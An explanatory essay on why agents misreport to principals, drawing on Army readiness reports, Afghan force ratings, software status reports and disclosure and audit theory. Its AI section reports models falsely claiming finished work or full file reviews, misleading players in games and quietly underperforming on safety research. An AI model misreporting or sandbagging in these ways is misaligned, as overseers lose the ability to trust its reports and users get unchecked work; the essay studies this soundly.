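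The people receiving the reports often knew they were unreliable. A staff officer at the Pentagon said, "Nobody believes the data", and another admitted to sending inaccurate data while serving in a unit. Former battalion commanders said many of the slides showing them 100% compliance had probably been too optimistic.

But discounting every report penalises honesty. If headquarters assumes that all figures are 15 points too high, a commander who truthfully reports 85% will seem to have achieved 70%, and so has another reason to report 100%. Truthful senders in Cai and Wang's game had the same problem, because many receivers assumed they were exaggerating.

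Wong and Gerras recommend that senior leaders remove some of the requirements instead of leaving junior officers to choose which ones to ignore. They also want leaders to aim for full compliance but accept truthful reports of 85% in some areas. The problem may extend beyond the Army. A website that republished part of the study as *Lying to Ourselves, Part One* added a note that the study's themes apply beyond one military service.

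### Ratings that also judge the rater

A principal can ask someone other than the agent for a rating, but that person may also gain from a high one. The United States and its allies faced this problem in Afghanistan while training the army and police to take over the country's security. From 2005 they rated Afghan units with a system called Capability Milestone, whose top rating, CM1, was for units that could operate independently.

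The trainers' success depended on these units improving. Their governments also wanted to bring troops home. According to PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* (2010), the United States aimed to begin withdrawing in July 2011 if security conditions allowed, and preparing Afghan forces to take over was central to the plan. A high rating was therefore good news for the Afghan unit, its trainers and the officials planning the withdrawal.

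The system went five years without an independent evaluation. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US government watchdog, carried out the first in 2010. Its staff interviewed American, allied and Afghan officials, reviewed assessment documents and visited 18 army and police units. SIGAR (2010) concluded that the ratings were unreliable.

One problem was that the ratings reflected factors such as equipment and training more than the ability to fight, according to Dawn, which cited the Financial Times' account of the audit. A unit could therefore improve its rating by receiving trucks and completing courses, even if it couldn't plan or carry out an operation. Raters could report truthfully and still mislead anyone who took the rating as a measure of readiness.

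The ratings were also inconsistent. According to CBS News, the audit found that units with the same rating sometimes had different abilities, and that highly rated units often got worse as soon as their American mentors left. *Inspectors Call Afghan Police Tracking System a Failure* (Chatterjee, 2010) reported that 67 of 101 police units rated capable of working independently had regressed within a year.

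The 67 ratings may still have been accurate when the raters gave them. Some units may have lost good officers or equipment during the year. Others may have had a good month when the raters visited, in which case even an honest second rating would probably have been lower. But a principal deciding whether to withdraw the mentors needed to know whether a unit could keep working without them. If regressing counts as failure, the top rating was right about a third of the time. At that rate, leaving these units on their own would have been worthwhile only if each failure did no more than about half as much harm as a success did good.

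Officers told Wong and Gerras that ratings of partner forces often depended on how far the American unit had got through its deployment. One colonel said the ratings fell to red when he arrived and rose to green when he was ready to leave. A low rating at the start and a high one at the end make a commander's tour look successful. Successive commanders could each report an improvement even if the partner unit never changed.

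A principal could detect this pattern by comparing each commander's last rating with the next commander's first. If ratings regularly fall at the handover, when the unit has hardly had time to change, they probably depend on who gives them.

The US Department of Defense and NATO introduced a new rating system for Afghan units while the audit was under way, according to a later SIGAR report cited by the blog emptywheel. In April 2012, the department told Congress that more units had reached the top level. The Government Accountability Office found that this was partly because the definitions had changed, according to a news report quoted by emptywheel. The department had rated 15 of 219 army units as able to operate "independently with assistance" from foreign advisers. A reader who saw only that more units had the top rating could have wrongly concluded that those units were ready to work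 without advisers.

By 2014 the American troops who rated Afghan forces were leaving. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) called for better plans to keep the assessments going. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014) reported that, with fewer American observers, Afghan forces would have to rate themselves. The Department of Defense had no plan for validating the results, so the ratings were becoming harder to check just as Afghan forces were taking on more responsibility.

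SIGAR later traced part of the problem to the schedule. Government Executive (2017) quotes SIGAR's finding that military plans and Afghan forces "were created under politically constrained timelines" rather than based on realistic assessments of readiness. If a principal has already decided when to hand over authority, the people rating readiness have little reason to report "not ready", because that rating can only embarrass them.

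### Status reports on software projects

Software project managers also misreport whether their projects are on schedule. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) studied 56 experienced project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. More than 40% of the reports therefore made the project look better than the manager believed it was.

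A manager can also be sincerely wrong about a project. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) models these honest errors together with deliberate slanting, and finds that the two can create very large gaps between true and reported status. For example, suppose managers recognise 80% of troubled projects and honestly report 60% of those they recognise. Executives will then hear about only 48% of the troubled projects. If managers are trained to recognise every troubled project but keep slanting their reports as before, executives will still hear about only 60%.

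*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, which draws on its authors' studies from the previous 15 years, suggests why managers slant their reports. Employees who have seen others suffer for delivering bad news fear the same treatment. One interviewee had written many reports about a project's problems and passed them as far up as possible. The company eventually took this person out to lunch, thanked them and ended their job.

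People were less likely to report a problem if they thought that they were responsible for it and that there was still time to fix it. Delay can be reasonable when the repair really is quick. But people tend to underestimate how long their work will take, as the studies of student deadlines found. A manager who expects to fix a fault before anyone notices may therefore hide it for much longer than planned.

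The more power an executive had over a manager's career, the more the manager's reports tended to err toward optimism. Managers were also less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed. Companies often put a powerful executive in charge of an important project to help it get money and staff, but this can make its status reports less reliable. Many of these findings come from surveys and hypothetical cases, in which people may describe themselves as more candid than they are.

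### How bad news gets lost on the way up

In a large organisation, the principal seldom hears directly from the agent. Suppose that a company commander reports "not ready" and that the report passes through four offices before it reaches the principal. Each office has a 10% chance of softening it to "ready", perhaps because someone expects to solve the problem soon. Nobody changes a "ready" to "not ready". The chance that the bad news arrives intact is

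0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66.

About a third of the reports that a company is unready never reach the principal, even though each office passes on nine out of ten of those it receives. If half of all companies are ready and every company commander reports truthfully, the principal will hear "ready" from all the ready companies and 34% of the unready ones. The probability that a company reported as ready is ready is therefore 1/1.34, or about 0.74.

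| Chance that each office softens a bad report | Bad reports that reach the principal | Probability that a company reported as ready is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.63 |

If the principal's threshold is 0.9, each office could soften at most about 2.9% of the bad reports it receives. If there were only one office between the company and the principal, it could soften up to about 11%. An organisation can therefore make its reports more reliable by removing layers, even if the people who remain are no more honest than before.

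The calculation assumes that each office decides independently and that all bad reports are equally easy to soften. In practice, some reports are more awkward than others. If every office tends to soften the same ones, fewer reports get lost overall, but the most awkward ones are lost. These may include those the principal most needs to see, such as a report of a serious fault in a project that a senior executive has championed.

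Bad news can get lost even when nobody softens it. Suppose that each headquarters oversees three units and reports "green" if at least two of them are green. With three levels of headquarters above 27 companies, the top one can report green when as few as 8 companies are green and 19 are red. This happens only if the red companies are spread in the most misleading way. But if each company independently has a 70% chance of being ready, the top headquarters will still report green about 96% of the time, with an average of eight companies unready. If each headquarters passed up the number of red companies instead of a single colour, the total would reach the top.

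Each layer also takes time. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that his brigade's report was due on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, which meant the companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet. Everyone, including the battalion commander, knew the reports were inaccurate.

*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recommends asking people at several levels as one remedy. In the example with four offices, the principal could also hear from the company through a separate channel with a single 10% chance of softening. If the two channels are independent, the bad news will be lost in both only 3.4% of the time. A principal who clears the company only when both report "ready" can be about 97% sure that it is. This works much less well if people in both channels fear the same superior, since they may soften the same reports.

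The principal must also be willing to act on bad news. HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, largely failed when it opened in October 2013. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on its findings in April. Yet some members of Congress said they had heard as late as September that the project was on track. In interviews about other troubled projects, auditors said executives often played down or ignored their warnings. Employees who see this have even less reason to report the next problem.

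## How AI systems misreport their work

Training alone can give an AI system an incentive to misreport its work, even if it has no hidden plan. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader judges work partly by how finished it looks, training will favour reports that make work look finished.

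Suppose a model can't complete a long task. If it admits this, it scores 0.5 for what it has done. If it says it has finished, it scores 1 when the grader believes it and 0 when the grader finds out. If the grader catches fewer than half of these false claims, they score higher on average than admissions, and training on many such tasks will make them more common, although nobody wanted them.

The same habit could arise with a perfect grader. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the training tasks are short enough for a model to finish every time, doing the work and reporting it always go together. The scores then can't show whether the model has learned to finish its work or only to say that it has. The difference appears later, when someone gives it a long or tedious task. Smyth and colleagues offer both accounts as possible explanations but tested neither.

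### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research writes that, in his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. He calls it apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals.

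Most of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test any of the new code. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

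Another model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found the fault when he tried to use the machines, and the model then showed that it knew about the errors.

He also tried to make false reports harder by adding a check that let the model stop only after it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The model sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true. Like the training certificates that US Army officers signed, the statement was required before moving on, and the model could meet that requirement just by printing the words.

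Greenblatt says he gives AI systems unusually hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision, so ordinary users probably see less of the problem. For many of his examples, he can't be sure whether the model lacked the ability or the inclination to do better. He has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. He suspects the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits and motivated reasoning, not from a deliberate aim.

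Few replies to the essay disputed it. One reader added that agents in another project had marked the tasks in a hacking challenge as completed without solving them. Another expected automated safety research to contain a lot of cheating but also real progress.

A stronger objection is that some of these failures may be innocent mistakes. Such mistakes could be the greater danger, because a model that tries hard and still gets a difficult problem wrong leaves fewer signs of error. Greenblatt's examples can't show how much of the problem comes from such mistakes, and one heavy user's experience can't show how often false reports occur.

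### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues measured how often such misreports occur when an agent must review a set of files and write a short brief. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vets mathematical proofs (240 files) or plans a software team's next stretch of work (519 documents). Each set contains one to four planted defects.

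The researchers tried to make the work long but feasible. Every set of files was short enough for each of the eight proprietary models to handle at once, and all the tools worked. The instructions did not pressure the agent to finish quickly or hide anything, and they asked it to say how it had scoped its review. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

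Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent's tools had shown it a single line that appeared in no other file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

| Model | Reviews that opened every file | Incomplete reviews: gap admitted | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned | Incomplete reviews: full review falsely claimed |
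|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
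| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Agents could also be candid. In another run on the same proofs, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 line by line and told the user that a group of 113 unread proofs was the main gap in its account.

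An agent's claim to have opened every file was true at most 47% of the time. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409 others, so the claim would be true in only 366 of 775 cases even if every agent that had opened all the files said so. Agents with incomplete reviews made the claim 53% of the time, so it should raise a principal's odds that the review was complete by a factor of at most about 1.9. An agent could also make a true claim after shallow work. In 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines.

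The false claims often concealed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The claim itself didn't cause the misses, since agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it and only 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were in the proof scenario, where defects were hard to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could arrange another.

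Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they can divide up the reading. They ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring the main agent to delegate work to subagents (AI agents that it directs) in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects that agents reported from 50% to 70%. Yet the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

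Delegation still helped the user overall. It reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to about 31% because the agents completed more of the work. They didn't become more willing to admit gaps, although the incomplete reviews may have been the harder ones, which makes the two groups difficult to compare.

These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to all AI work. The researchers chose large sets of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which may have made Anthropic's results look worse.

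### Measuring false reports without judging intent

To show that someone lied, an investigator has to show that they believed something other than what they said. This is difficult with people, and researchers have no agreed way to establish what a language model believes. OverclaimBench avoids the problem by comparing what an agent said it did with what the log shows it did. If an agent reports "I read all 240 files" and the log shows that 239 of them never reached the model, the report is false, whatever the reason.

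The measure doesn't depend on the quality of the work either. An agent can overclaim and still find every defect, or admit that it read a third of the files and find none. The measure therefore separates misreporting from low ability, which a count of failed tasks would not do, and from overconfident forecasts of success.

Deciding whether a report discloses a gap still takes some judgement. The researchers gave this job to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the final report and a list of the unopened files. They repeated each judgement eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap. Both count as misleading, so these disagreements don't affect the overall share of misleading reports.

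The agent's intent matters little to a principal deciding whether to release the payments service, because the unread files are just as dangerous whether the agent was confused or lying. Intent matters more when the principal is choosing how to prevent the next false report.

### Reports from everyday coding work

False claims are also common outside tests designed to produce them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, examined conversations between software developers and the agents they used on their own projects. The researchers sampled 435 work reports and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

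The 37% figure is lower than the 55% of all reports that were misleading in OverclaimBench, but the two figures measure different things. A developer's report may contain many separate claims, and one wrong number is enough to include it in the 37%. OverclaimBench covers only claims about the extent of a review.

The researchers studied what kinds of false claims agents make using a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

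| Kind of false claim | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 69.3% | An agent said a rebuilt plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real service. It still hung. |
| Misreporting what it observed | 13.3% | An agent said the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when there were 10. |
| Giving a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without having isolated it. |
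| Attributing evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. They cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user is more likely to notice that a plugin still hangs than that an explanation names the wrong cause, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones counted here.

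Agents that overstated their success had usually done some real work. Most commonly, in 110 claims, the agent called a job complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. In 56, the agent treated a real step, such as an edit or a passing test, as proof of a result that the step didn't establish. A principal who checks only that the agent did something will therefore miss most of these errors.

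Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, though half the cases took under six minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking.

### Language models as senders

Work reports show that agents misreport, but not whether they misreport more when they have more to gain. Researchers can test this with games that economists designed for people. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the sender's position in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. The instructions gave each model a number between 0 and 1 and its bias b, the amount by which it wanted the receiver to overshoot that number.

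The researchers measured how much the messages revealed about the number, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (enough to tell which of 20 equal bands it was in). They left one model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the averages because it ignored the required format too often.

| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
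| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

Diverging interests reduced the information in the models' messages, by about 18% at the largest bias. But the messages still contained far more information than the theory predicts, as people's messages did in Cai and Wang's experiment.

The effect on literal truth was much greater. With no bias, the models reported the true number. With a bias of just 0.01, 99.5% of their messages were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.12, a model given 0.50 typically reported 0.62. A receiver who took that report literally would choose too high a number. But a sender can be almost always wrong and still be very informative, because a receiver who knew the bias could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth.

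A principal shouldn't count on being able to make this correction. These models sent each message as a one-off, so they couldn't learn that the receiver was subtracting the bias and exaggerate more in response.

It made almost no difference whether the instructions told the models to maximise their payoff or stressed honesty. The newer models were also capable of being strategically vague. When the researchers told them how many grades the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct grade in 84% to 99% of its messages. Without that hint, none of the models adopted the equilibrium.

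The models would have done worse by being vague, however. The experiment's receiver was a statistical program that had learned what each kind of message usually meant, so it could correct for a constant exaggeration. At a bias of 0.12, a sender that revealed the number lost 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 for one that used the equilibrium's two grades. So the models' openness is weak evidence that they would stay open if vagueness helped them.

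Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models would lie for an advantage when nothing in their instructions suggested lying. A model chose option A or B, then wrote a message to another player, who chose afterwards. In the main game, the players had opposing interests, so the model could gain by misleading the other player about its choice. The researchers ran each version of the game 144 times with each of 18 models, most of them well behind the current leading models, and counted how often the message contradicted the choice.

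| Compared with a version in which... | Models that misreported significantly more in the main game |
|---|---|
| all payoffs were zero | 11 of 18 |
| the other player had already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| the instructions included "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 8 of 18 |
| both players could get their best result together | 4 of 18 |

Every model misreported in at least some versions. The highest rate in the main game was about half. With only two options, a message that is wrong half the time gives the other player no information, which game theorists call babbling.

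The small difference from the cooperative game is harder to interpret. In 244 messages in that game, the models promised option A, which could give both players their best result, when they had chosen the safer B. In only 66 did they promise B when they had chosen A. The models may have been trying to get the other player to cooperate while protecting themselves, in which case misreporting could benefit them in the cooperative game too.

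Taylor and Bergen found that models with better scores on two reasoning tests tended to respond more to the incentive to mislead. Two models with extra training in reasoning also misreported more in the main game than their ordinary counterparts. This is only a correlation, since such models differ in other ways. Wording also affected the behaviour. One model misreported significantly less in the main game when told more about what the other player knew.

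### Error, trained habit or strategy

AI agents may misreport their work because they are mistaken, because training has given them a habit of claiming success, or because they respond to what they could gain from a false report. These explanations lead to different predictions.

In one test, AI agents overrated their work much more often than they underrated it, which suggests that their mistakes were not simply random. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot and say at the end whether they had succeeded. A hidden program checked the result. For GPT-6 Astra and two set-ups of Claude Opus 5, the agents claimed success in 27 of 99 failed attempts but claimed failure in only 2 of 126 successful ones.

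Honest error can still explain some of this imbalance. An agent can keep trying if it thinks it has failed, but it stops once it thinks it has succeeded, so the mistakes left at the end are mostly false beliefs in success. An agent may wrongly believe it has succeeded because it didn't check, and its surroundings can encourage that belief.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested six browser agents on websites altered in ways that a careful user could notice and work around. In 75% of the failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Some of the altered sites returned a success response without saving anything, so an agent that reported success there was repeating the site's false response. The agents failed 70% of those tasks.

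Error is a less convincing explanation for OverclaimBench, where no message told Claude Sonnet 5 that it had read the 239 proofs it left unopened. It may still have lost track of its own work. Smyth and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes restated a faulty proof step correctly and then certified the proof, as if they had recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of them. A model could similarly describe, by mistake, the thorough review that normally precedes such a brief instead of the one it carried out.

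Greenblatt observed that models readily admit unfinished work when asked, which suggests that they often have the information needed to report it accurately. But asking "Did you complete the full instructions?" also hints that something is wrong, and he has seen models take a request to look for problems as a sign that a problem exists. A better test would also ask agents that had finished. If they answered no too, the admissions would be little evidence that models can tell when their work is unfinished.

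Of the possible explanations for false work reports, trained habit fits the evidence best. The OverclaimBench agents had no stated incentive to overclaim, yet they claimed full reviews about as often after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading nearly all of it. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more candid about their gaps. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI has blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Bottman and Oblomkov's small models learned to call faulty code correct when nothing checked that answer.

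The wording of the reports also varied by model, which suggests habit. Grok-4.6 usually left a gap unmentioned, while the Claude models usually falsely claimed a full review. The software around the model may contribute, since the four openly available models all ran inside Anthropic's coding tool and also made more false claims than omissions.

The best evidence that models misreport strategically comes from Taylor and Bergen's games, where many models misreported more when doing so could help them. But the games stated the payoffs, and models may have learned from texts on game theory how players in such games behave. A coding agent writing a report isn't given a table of payoffs. It could still respond to cues about who will check its work. OverclaimBench didn't vary those cues, so its results can't rule this out.

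An agent can also misreport its work by doing less than it can and presenting the result as its best effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A principal who assumes that agents only exaggerate how much they have finished could overlook this kind of misreporting.

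## Checking reports by audits and tests

A principal needs an agent's report because checking every claim would take too much time. Finding out whether a coding agent's review of a payments service was sound, for example, can take as long as doing the review again. The principal therefore needs to learn a lot from a few checks, or get the agent to supply the proof.

### Asking for evidence

An agent can say it is ready without having passed any trials, but it can't show a record of passing them unless it can forge one. Economists call evidence that an agent can withhold but not fake "hard evidence". Deciding what to conclude is difficult when the agent shows no such evidence.

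Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

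The economist Paul Milgrom made a similar argument in the same year. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it, the firm with the best news discloses it, so silence shows that a firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then also prefers to disclose, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of agent, with readiness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each agent has a record that proves its readiness, which it can freely show or withhold. The principal gives each agent authority equal to its expected readiness, and every agent wants as much authority as possible.

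| Agents who stay silent | Average readiness of silent agents | Silent agents who would gain by showing their record |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.5 | Those at 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Those at 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 | Those at 0.4 |
| Those at 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

The process stops when only the weakest agents are silent, and silence then indicates a readiness of 0.2. Smith proves the general result in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In any silent group whose members differ, the best agent is better than the group's average, so it gains by showing its record.

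For a yes-or-no decision, the principal needs less detail than this. With a threshold of 0.7, it can clear the agents that prove a readiness of 0.8 and refuse all the others. But a principal that clears agents by default may never see the evidence. With a threshold of 0.45, it would clear an agent it knew nothing about, because average readiness is 0.5. The agents at 0.6 and 0.8 then have no reason to show their records, and the principal clears the weaker agents too.

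In another, better equilibrium, the two stronger kinds show their records and the principal refuses anyone who doesn't. The principal can bring this about by announcing in advance that it will clear only those who show their records.

The evidence has to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who states their medical school and number of malpractice suits with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can easily verify the second claim, partly because "best" is too vague. Similarly, an observer could confirm "we crossed this river at night in under five hours," but "we are fully prepared" is only an assertion.

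The evidence must also be relevant to the task. Proof that an Afghan army unit had its trucks and had finished its courses would have been weak evidence that it could hold a district.

Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of evidence when quality is too hard to verify. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can easily see whether it breaks down. Buyers should suspect that the car is bad if the seller offers less than a full warranty. A principal can likewise suspect bad work from a contractor who refuses to pay for breakdowns.

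### When silence doesn't mean "unready"

Some agents that are ready cannot prove it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. In the explanation Smith sets out, a manager may have nothing to disclose and be unable to prove that. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news.

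Suppose there are 400 agents, 100 of each of the four kinds, and half of each kind have no record because nobody supervised their trials. These 200 agents have an average readiness of 0.5. If only the agents at 0.2 hid their records, 250 agents would be silent, with an average readiness of 0.44. The agents at 0.4 would then do better to hide their records too, which would make 300 silent agents with an average of about 0.43. The agents at 0.6 would still gain by showing their records, so no one else would join the silent group.

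Weak agents therefore get some of the authority that should go to strong agents without records. A principal with a threshold of 0.7 should clear all 100 agents at 0.8, but it will refuse the 50 who can't prove their readiness. It can't clear every agent that offers no proof, because most of them are below its threshold.

Weak agents find it harder to hide when fewer agents lack records. If only 10% lack a record, agents with a readiness of 0.4 show theirs, and the average readiness of agents who stay silent is 0.29. In this example, the agents at 0.4 start hiding their records once more than a third of agents have none. A principal can therefore make silence more informative by running trials for every agent, or by having software log every action an AI agent takes, because an agent known to have a record can't pretend it has none.

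An agent may also show only its best evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds across several models of disclosure that unravelling fails when the principal doesn't know how much evidence the agent has and the agent can't prove that it has no more. In one of these models, the agent has a set of good and bad results and can show any selection of them.

Suppose an agent shows seven successful trials. If the principal knows that there were ten, it can conclude that the other three failed. If there could have been between seven and twenty, the success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. If the agent had to register each trial before starting it, the principal would know how many there were.

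Producing proof can also be expensive for the agent, for instance if a unit has to stop its normal work to run a trial. Suppose readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that showing proof costs the agent c, measured in units of authority. If agents below some level T stay silent, their average readiness is T/2. An agent at T gets T − c by showing proof and T/2 by staying silent, so it is indifferent when

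T − c = T/2, or T = 2c.

If trials cost an agent 0.1, agents with readiness below 0.2 stay silent. If the cost rises to 0.25, half of all agents stay silent, and the average readiness of the silent agents is 0.25. A principal who pays for the trials can lower this cost and get evidence from more agents.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat an agent with no evidence to show as one whose disclosure cost is infinite. They find that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. Where very bad outcomes are common, a firm with moderately bad news may pay to disclose it because investors would take silence to mean something worse.

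They also found that many companies' earnings forecasts contain bad news. A model with one fixed cost that everyone knows can't explain this, but a model with different private costs can. Such costs make silence harder to interpret, because a principal may not know whether an agent is hiding a bad record or would have difficulty producing a good one.

Even if all agents can easily provide evidence, the principal has to be suspicious enough of those who don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. In the example with four kinds of agent, if the principal takes silence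 to mean 0.45 instead of 0.2, agents at 0.4 have a reason to hide their records too.

### Auditing some reports at random

A principal can also let agents report freely and check some of the reports. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts between people who each know their own resources but must pay to verify one another's. The cost of verification helps explain why simple debt is so common, since a lender needs to inspect a borrower's books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. But agents usually gain by overstating their readiness, so the principal needs to check the high reports.

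A principal has to decide how often to check an agent's reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a teacher who sets a take-home exam and asks students to report their own scores. Students want high grades and can cheat freely, but the teacher can call some of them in and find out their true scores. For a principal, the grade could be how much authority it gives the agent.

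Their scheme uses a cutoff g and a maximum penalty x, and works as follows for an agent that reports a readiness of t:

- If t is at most g, the principal accepts the report without an audit and gives the agent a grade of g.
- If t is above g, the principal audits the agent with probability q = (t − g)/(t + x).
- If there is no audit, or the audit confirms the report, the agent gets a grade of t.
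- If the audit contradicts the report, the agent gets −x.

With x = 0, an agent caught lying gets no authority but suffers no further penalty.

Suppose an agent falsely reports some t above g. It gets t if the principal doesn't audit it and −x if the principal does. On average it gets

(1 − q)t − qx = t − q(t + x) = t − (t − g) = g.

A false report of g or less also brings a grade of g. A liar can therefore expect exactly g, however large the lie. An honest agent gets its true readiness or g, whichever is higher, so it can't gain by lying, whatever other agents do. The principal audits larger claims more often, by just enough to cancel the extra gain they would bring if believed.

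These are the audit rates for g = 0.5. The last row assumes that readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and that all agents are honest.

| Reported readiness | Audit rate if x = 0 | Audit rate if x = 1 | Audit rate if x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 21% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Average over all agents | 15% | 7% | 3% |

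The principal does fewer audits by grading weak agents too generously. With g = 0.5, an agent with readiness 0.1 gets a grade of 0.5, and agents are overgraded by 0.125 on average. Lowering g to 0.25 cuts the average excess to about 0.03, but raises the share of agents audited from 15% to 40% if x = 0. With both g and x at 0, the principal has to audit every agent that claims any readiness.

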